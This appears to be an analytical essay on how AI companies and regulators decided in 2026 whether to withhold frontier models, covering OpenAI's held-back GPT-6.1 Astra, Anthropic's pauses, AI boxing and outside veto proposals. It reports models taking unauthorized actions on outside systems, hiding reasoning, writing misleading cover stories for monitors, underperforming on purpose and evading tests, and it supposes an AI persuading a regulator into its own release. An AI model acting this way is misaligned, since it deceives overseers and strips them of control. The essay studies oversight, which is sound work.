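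On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the company's highest danger rating. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two days later, OpenAI began offering it to selected organizations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full hacking functions to a small group of testers.

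OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but on 28 September it said it would not. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that the company's own researchers had raised the concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorized behavior.

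The announcement came a day before both OpenAI's annual developer conference, when a new flagship would have been most welcome, and a planned meeting between AI executives and President Trump. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the previous week. It released a cheaper model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in the same week, so it still had something new to sell.

In November OpenAI described how it now confines its models. It trains frontier models without live internet access, runs them on isolated virtual machines and cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out. This setup is an AI box, and OpenAI built it after years in which companies mostly didn't confine their models. It applies during training and testing. Once a model passes a safety review and employees start to use it, the model gets more access, and OpenAI relies more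 on its behavior and on monitoring than on confinement.

### Anthropic's delays before and after its share listing

Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer after incidents in its tests, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work while product teams stopped developing new features. Each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before returning to its previous work.

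On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that current models would let researchers use the time well. He hoped companies could coordinate so that none would have to sacrifice its commercial advantage. Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5.

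Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October disclosed a recent decision to delay a new model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, "for more than a month" to protect the weights from theft. The company listed the delay among the risks to its business, warning that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and listed its shares on 19 November. The initial public offering raised $81 billion, the most on record, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI.

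On 30 November Amodei presented the delay as one of several voluntary safety measures. Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining from November to January to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows its users' intentions and human values. The company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

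Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* attributes the pause to safeguards that were not strong enough to prevent misuse. A CNN report carried by Scripps News quotes Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Anthropic kept selling the models it had already released.

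The last measure concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. Safety work is exempt. If each new model took 12 weeks to develop with help from the previous one, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by at most 17%, and probably by less, because researchers could keep using the older model in the meantime. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require could exceed the full 12 weeks.

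A six-week delay means more lost progress than it would have a year earlier. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At those rates, a complete six-week stop would lose as much progress as a stop of 8 to 18 weeks would have a year earlier. But Anthropic did not stop completely, since it could keep improving its existing models.

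### What Google released in the meantime

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and restricted access at first. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), an article hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 frontier models from mid-October to 18 November. Google claimed that the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, came first in a ranking of coding agents. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

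Google's releases gave customers an alternative while its competitors held models back. The releases do not show that Google was less careful, because its models may have met standards that GPT-6.1 Astra did not. But a company can seldom check whether a rival's models met such standards, and it loses customers to that rival either way.

### Employees who doubt that release can be safe

Six days before Amodei's November essay, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* on conversations with more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees said executives no longer grasped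 how severe the risks were, and people who knew what release would involve feared that executives would put profits first.

Mills does not say what share of the staff holds these views, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to speak to a reporter. But senior people had expressed similar concerns openly. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases.

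One proposal was to deploy frontier models only internally. Anthropic's spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that the company's responsibility starts in training and includes how it uses models itself. The spokesperson is right, because employees give internal models tools and use them to develop the next generation. In 2026, unreleased models acted on outside computer systems.

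Deploying a model only internally would prevent customers from misusing it, but would also make the company the only user of its most powerful system and the main judge of its behavior. Outsiders have found faults that a company's own tests missed, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, which ChatGPT users noticed.

A company can also sell or publish what a model produces without letting anyone else use the model. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the same result that a visitor brings out of the box in Feynman's story. Publishing such a proof advertises abilities that customers can't use.

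### How a model's behavior affects the decision

None of these accounts describes a model asking executives to release it, but executives rely on test results, which depend on how the model behaves. In the AI-box game, the AI player announces the result of each test. A model that recognizes a test and behaves better during it has some of the same power over the results.

Mills's sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. Both companies' policies account for such deception. OpenAI says that if a model may be deliberately underperforming, it will assume the model is more capable than its results suggest. Anthropic recommends that developers of the most advanced models consider whether AI systems have manipulated much of the evidence about their own safety.

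OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after seeing enough unauthorized conduct from the model. Microsoft had likewise restricted its Bing chatbot after the chatbot wrote that it wanted to be free. But a company that holds back the models it catches misbehaving still releases those it fails to catch. Suppose 20 of every 100 models would exceed their permissions in use. If tests catch 80% of these, the company holds back 16 models and releases 84, including 4 that would exceed their permissions, or about 5%. If later models are better at hiding and tests catch only 20%, it holds back 4 and releases 96, including 16 that would exceed their permissions, or about 17%. The company would see fewer failures in testing and might conclude that its models had become safer.

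### Whether outsiders can verify the delays

Tech Trenches argues that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that a pause had happened. Outsiders had not seen the original November date for pretraining and would not see the work begin. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. To outsiders, an ordinary engineering delay would look the same as one chosen for safety.

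The prospectus is some evidence that the delay was real, because a company can face legal action for making false statements to investors. Tech Trenches accepts this and believes Anthropic did delay something. But outsiders can't use the prospectus to check how long the delay lasted or how much of it Anthropic would have needed anyway.

Outsiders can check release decisions more easily than training decisions. Anyone could see in October that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, and *The Wall Street Journal* had reported OpenAI's decision before the company announced it. OpenAI's reasons are harder to verify because it has not published the tests the model failed.

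Letting outside evaluators work inside Anthropic could be a remedy. In September Amodei promised them access similar to an employee's, and called this the key step in making a promise to slow down verifiable. METR's researchers were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, although the company redacted from their report most of the evidence they found most informative. Evaluators could record planned training dates and later confirm whether the company had kept to them. They could also check which research used a new model during the 14-day wait. Tech Trenches notes that Amodei's essay does not say that anyone will make either check.

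### What the share price shows

Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened on 30 November and closed 15.9% higher, a gain of roughly $200 billion for a company worth about $1.3 trillion. Tech Trenches took the rise as a sign that investors did not think a six-week delay would hurt the company.

However, investors had other reasons to buy. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares. Traders who expected this could have bought earlier in the day. Rumors had also spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to break encryption. The company had not confirmed the rumors, and some experts thought they were overblown, but investors may have taken them as evidence of a stronger lead.

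Anthropic had disclosed the delay to pretraining before investors could buy the shares, so it was not new information. The essay added the pause on new releases, the 14-day wait and a proposal for regulation that might help a large company by burdening smaller competitors. The rise in the share price therefore cannot show whether investors welcomed the delay, ignored it or would have pushed the shares higher without it. An extension in January, on a day with no index change, would be a better test.

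### Whether a company will refuse when it is behind

The decisions of 2026 may show that companies can refuse a release for safety reasons and accept the loss, or that they delay only while they are ahead of competitors or have something else to sell.

| Decision | How long it lasted | What the company could still sell |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | February to June, with limited access from April | Its older models |
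| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra | From 28 September, with no release by 18 November | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Anthropic delays pretraining | November to at least January | All its released models, including Fable 5.2 |
| Anthropic pauses general release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November, with no end date | The same |

According to Amodei, Anthropic had a lead of several months when it held Mythos back. It announced its November pause three weeks after releasing its 5.2 models and less than two weeks after raising $81 billion. Its past behavior also gives some reason for doubt. In 2022 Anthropic held back the first Claude, then released it once ChatGPT had started the AI race anyway.

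GPT-6.1 Astra is the best evidence that a company can hold back a model even while losing ground to competitors. Seven weeks after the announcement, OpenAI was still citing it as a model it had held back, although Google had since released its Gemini 4 models and Anthropic its 5.2 models. Anthropic also paused releases after Google claimed first place in coding agents, an important market for Anthropic, which is evidence against the idea that Anthropic delays only when it is ahead.

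Amodei (2026) believes that caution can also bring commercial advantages. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top" in which other companies become more interested in a safety practice when new recruits tell them they chose Anthropic because of it. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, demand can push companies toward restraint as well as release, and a delay may hurt a company's business less than it appears to.

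Amodei concedes that this works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore encourages its competitors to race toward more powerful AI as well as better safety. He considers even the best safety practices badly inadequate, so he thinks the safety gains don't justify the race. Amodei still rejects stopping altogether, because he thinks it is infeasible and does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

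The evidence so far shows that both companies can delay a model for weeks or months while still selling other strong models. Neither has yet held back a model when doing so would have left it far behind for a long time. Dismissing every delay as one the market allowed would be unfair, because then no refusal could count as real. The second conclusion needs a prediction that could prove wrong, such as that Anthropic will resume releases soon after a competitor launches a clearly better model, even if Anthropic's safeguards have barely improved. Anthropic could make this easier to check by publishing in advance the test results its safeguards must achieve before it resumes.

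## Giving someone outside the company the power to block a release

Anthropic and OpenAI each made their own decision to hold back Claude Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, and each decides when its safeguards are good enough for release. A regulator with the power to block a release would not lose revenue by using it. In 2026 governments and companies proposed several ways to involve outsiders in the decision, but most let outsiders examine a model without letting them block its release.

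### The block of June 2026

On 10 June, a day after Anthropic released Fable 5, Dario Amodei called for the US government to regulate frontier models much as it regulates airplanes. He wanted mandatory testing, with the government able to block or reverse the release of a model that failed (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*).

Two days later the government reversed a release, though not in the way he had proposed. Hendrix (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos Recall and the White House's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, recounts that the Department of Commerce used export controls to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by disabling both models for every customer, which took Fable 5 offline for about 18 days.

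According to Anthropic, the government believed it had learned of a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that models already on sale posed the same risk, and that one narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. Export controls were also an odd remedy, since Americans can use a jailbreak just as well as foreigners can.

The case shows that a government with the legal power can stop a frontier model within hours. It also shows how someone can lobby an outside gatekeeper. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) traces the episode to a phone call from Andy Jassy, the chief executive of Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and develops its own models. Jassy may have been right to raise the alarm, but nobody outside the government could tell how much weight officials gave to his evidence and how much to his position.

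### What the other arrangements allow

| Arrangement | Who decides | What outsiders can stop | Evidence | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Availability in the EU | Company documents and the Commission's own evaluations | Yes, with fines |
| US executive order of June | The company | Nothing | What officials find during early access | No |
| White House accord | The company | Nothing | Internal controls and an outside auditor | No |
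| Amodei's November proposal | A federal agency | Training, internal deployment and release | Risk assessments, mandatory tests and embedded evaluators | Yes, if Congress adopts it |
| Altman and Brockman's statement | Not specified | Not specified | Proof of safeguards at each level of capability | Not specified |

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model itself, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, a developer doesn't need the Commission's approval before launch, and withdrawing a model from the European market doesn't stop the developer from training a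 successor elsewhere.

President Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary review of AI models before release. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the government asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in an earlier draft. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that objections from industry, including from David Sacks, an investor who had advised the White House on AI, delayed the signing of the stricter draft. Even if officials find a serious fault during that month, the company can still release the model.

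The details of the review are also secret. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates of AI regulation asked Trump in September to publish them. Secrecy can protect information about security flaws, but the public then can't tell whether officials approved a model because it was safe or because its developer was persuasive.

States have led the way on binding rules in the United States. Lawmakers behind three of the strongest state laws warned in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026) that AI agents had cheated on tests, hacked companies and tried to trick people into installing malicious software. Illinois's SB 315 is the leading example of a state law that relies on audits. An audit can expose a company that breaks its own safety rules and give officials grounds to act, but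 finding a problem does not give the auditor the power to keep a model off the market.

The White House accord of 29 September covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, the Associated Press reported. Trump, who signed it with six technology companies, called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes it as a commitment by companies to police themselves. Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that voluntary promises were not enough, because a single company that drops them can endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The accord doesn't fix this weakness of the any-one rule, because each company can break its promise.

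### Seeing a problem and being able to stop it

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. They can check whether the company's safety practices are adequate and whether staff follow them. For example, they could read a warning raised during training and ask what happened to it, whereas an outsider who tests only the finished model might never learn that staff had ignored it.

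Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic already does voluntarily. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that he compares them to bank supervisors, who work alongside a bank's staff. But a bank supervisor belongs to an agency that can give the bank orders, while an evaluator invited by a company can only advise, and the company can end the arrangement or withhold the most useful evidence.

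Evaluators need a way to report what they see to someone with the power to act on it. Suppose they notice nine out of ten dangerous models, but the company acts on only half of their warnings. Their warnings would stop 45% of dangerous models. A regulator who can block any model but relies on company reports that reveal only half of the dangerous ones would stop 50%. If the evaluators report to that regulator, together they could stop 90%.

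### Amodei's proposal for a regulator

Amodei's June proposal covered model releases. The broader version of 30 November, quoted in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, would also let the government block training and internal deployment if they posed "an unacceptable risk to the public".

Companies would have to assess risks whenever they began training a frontier model or deploying it internally. They would also have to publicly disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would then test the models, mainly for risks involving biology, hacking, loss of control and national security. A regulator would therefore have the company's assessment, independent test results and reports from embedded evaluators.

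The regulator could also lengthen the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants before a company uses a much more capable model to improve future ones. It would set capability thresholds and block models that crossed them without matching improvements in safety. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that complies should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness.

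Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, supports the power to block models but would prefer to slow progress by capping the computing power companies use for AI research. The disagreement is partly about what a regulator can measure. An inspector can count chips and record how long they run, but deciding whether safeguards have kept up with a model's abilities takes judgment. A cap therefore leaves less room for a company, or an AI, to argue its way past the regulator. But it slows harmless research along with dangerous research, and better algorithms can let a company do more with the same chips.

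Congress had not adopted the proposal when Amodei published it. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* reports that large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections had made safety legislation more likely. In June, two members of Congress, Obernolte and Trahan (2026), had already circulated a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* with a section on governing frontier AI.

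### Altman and Brockman's limits without an enforcer

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limiting how capable a superintelligence may become relative to people. They argued that people might be unable to control even a well-aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding.

The limits would rise in steps. According to UA.News, before moving to a higher level of capability, a company would have to show that it had protected itself against the risks at that level. The first requirement would be monitoring, meaning that people can see and understand what the model is doing.

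OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if choosing among eight equally likely continuations, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories calculate it differently. This matters partly because models divide text into pieces of different lengths. If two models predict the same passage equally well, but one divides it into 250 pieces and the other into 200, a perplexity of 8 for the first corresponds to about 13 for the second. The second looks worse only because its pieces are longer.

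A limit based on perplexity alone could also let a model become dangerous. Training the model to complete tasks, or giving it better tools, can make it much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

Altman and Brockman do not say who would enforce the limits or what would happen to a company that exceeded them. OpenAI had earlier called for mandatory national regulation, with common testing and independent assessments, so it does not oppose an enforcer in principle. In September, however, Altman said that companies need not wait for legislation to begin slowing down, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. Companies can begin sooner than Congress can, but if a company decides for itself whether it has met the conditions for the next step, the limit depends on the people who want to take that step.

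### A regulator can be wrong, or under pressure

Putting one regulator in charge of every company makes the effects of any mistake much larger. Mint's *Did Dario Amodei's own AI warnings hand US Govt the justification* quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who called the June order "wildly overdramatic and also counterproductive". Allied governments had been using Mythos to find security flaws in critical systems, so taking it away also harmed safety. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, found the order baffling because the same administration had been willing to loosen controls on selling advanced chips to China.

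Amodei proposes a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, but still thinks a government veto is better than trusting companies to weigh the public interest against their own. Both are persuasive. A regulator that publishes its reasons and hears appeals will still make mistakes, but others can notice them, whereas a company can mistakenly release a model without any outside review beforehand.

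Lobbying is harder to prevent, and it can push a regulator either way. In the weeks around June, industry objections preceded the cut in the review period from 90 days to 30, and a call from one executive, Jassy, set off the recall of a model. A fixed procedure would help because it would put Jassy's evidence through the same tests as anyone else's.

### Whether large companies would write the rules

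Sacks accused Anthropic in 2025 of "regulatory capture", or shaping regulation to its own advantage, usually at the expense of competitors. Large companies can afford evaluators, audits and lawyers more easily than small ones. In October 2026 someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. Semafor reported that one of the company's leading lobbyists then promised to revise the bill, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws.

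OpenAI's leaders also have political influence, and a company can call for binding regulation while working to keep the rules light. Fortune's *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (2026) reports that Brockman has been the biggest donor to Leading the Future, a political group that lobbies for policies the AI industry favors.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replies that regulatory capture usually happens over years and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and are largely wary of the industry. This is a good reply to the charge that companies are using public essays to capture Congress, but it is less reassuring about what comes afterwards, because under Amodei's plan an agency would set the thresholds and license the testers, and few people outside the industry would follow that technical work. The agency could guard against capture by publishing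 its thresholds, barring staff from moving straight to the companies they regulate and applying the strictest rules only to developers of frontier models.

### Developers beyond the regulator's reach

The AI Futures Project's main criticism is that a national slowdown cannot last long enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so it would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China proved determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without falling behind.

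The group estimates that even a 60-to-90-day waiting period, starting in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of only about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Both estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the main benefit of the waiting period would be a little extra time.

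Amodei wants to protect the US lead by blocking exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, ending remote access from China to data centers, and guarding model weights against theft. These measures might make a domestic slowdown safer, but they don't bind a Chinese developer that already has enough chips. A country can also refuse to let a foreign company sell a model there, as the European Commission can in the EU. Governments have much less power over open weights, which people can download from abroad.

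### What a required approval changes

If a company and a regulator must both agree to a release, the unanimity rule applies to each model. Across the whole industry, though, any one company can propose a release, so a dangerous model gets out if the regulator and just one company make a mistake.

In Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's model, five companies deciding alone have a 58% chance of a harmful release. If a regulator with independent errors of the same size must also approve, the chance falls to about 9%. If two of the five companies are abroad and don't need approval, it rises to about 34%, which is why Lifland's objection is serious. The regulator would also wrongly block a beneficial release 16% of the time, however many companies wanted to go ahead.

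Requiring outside approval would restore much of the AI-box setup. One official or agency with no share in the profits could refuse, and nobody under its authority could lawfully release the model without its approval. Unlike the gatekeeper in the game, it could also run its own tests, consult colleagues and take its time.

However, an outside veto would also make persuasion by the AI more valuable. LaMDA gained no freedom by convincing an engineer who couldn't release it, but a model that convinced the head of an agency could remove the last barrier to its own release. If anyone, human or AI, raised the regulator's estimate of the model's value by enough to offset its actual harm, the regulator would favor release half the time. The chance of a harmful release by any of the five companies would then rise from 9% to 29%.

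The model could influence the regulator indirectly. A company might use it to draft its risk assessment, or officials might use an AI to summarize thousands of pages of evidence. The regulator could decide without seeing the model's arguments, as Claude Code's automatic reviewer does, and rely on test records and raw data instead. That would be hard to enforce at companies whose staff use the model for most of their work, and embedded evaluators would be in the best position to check.
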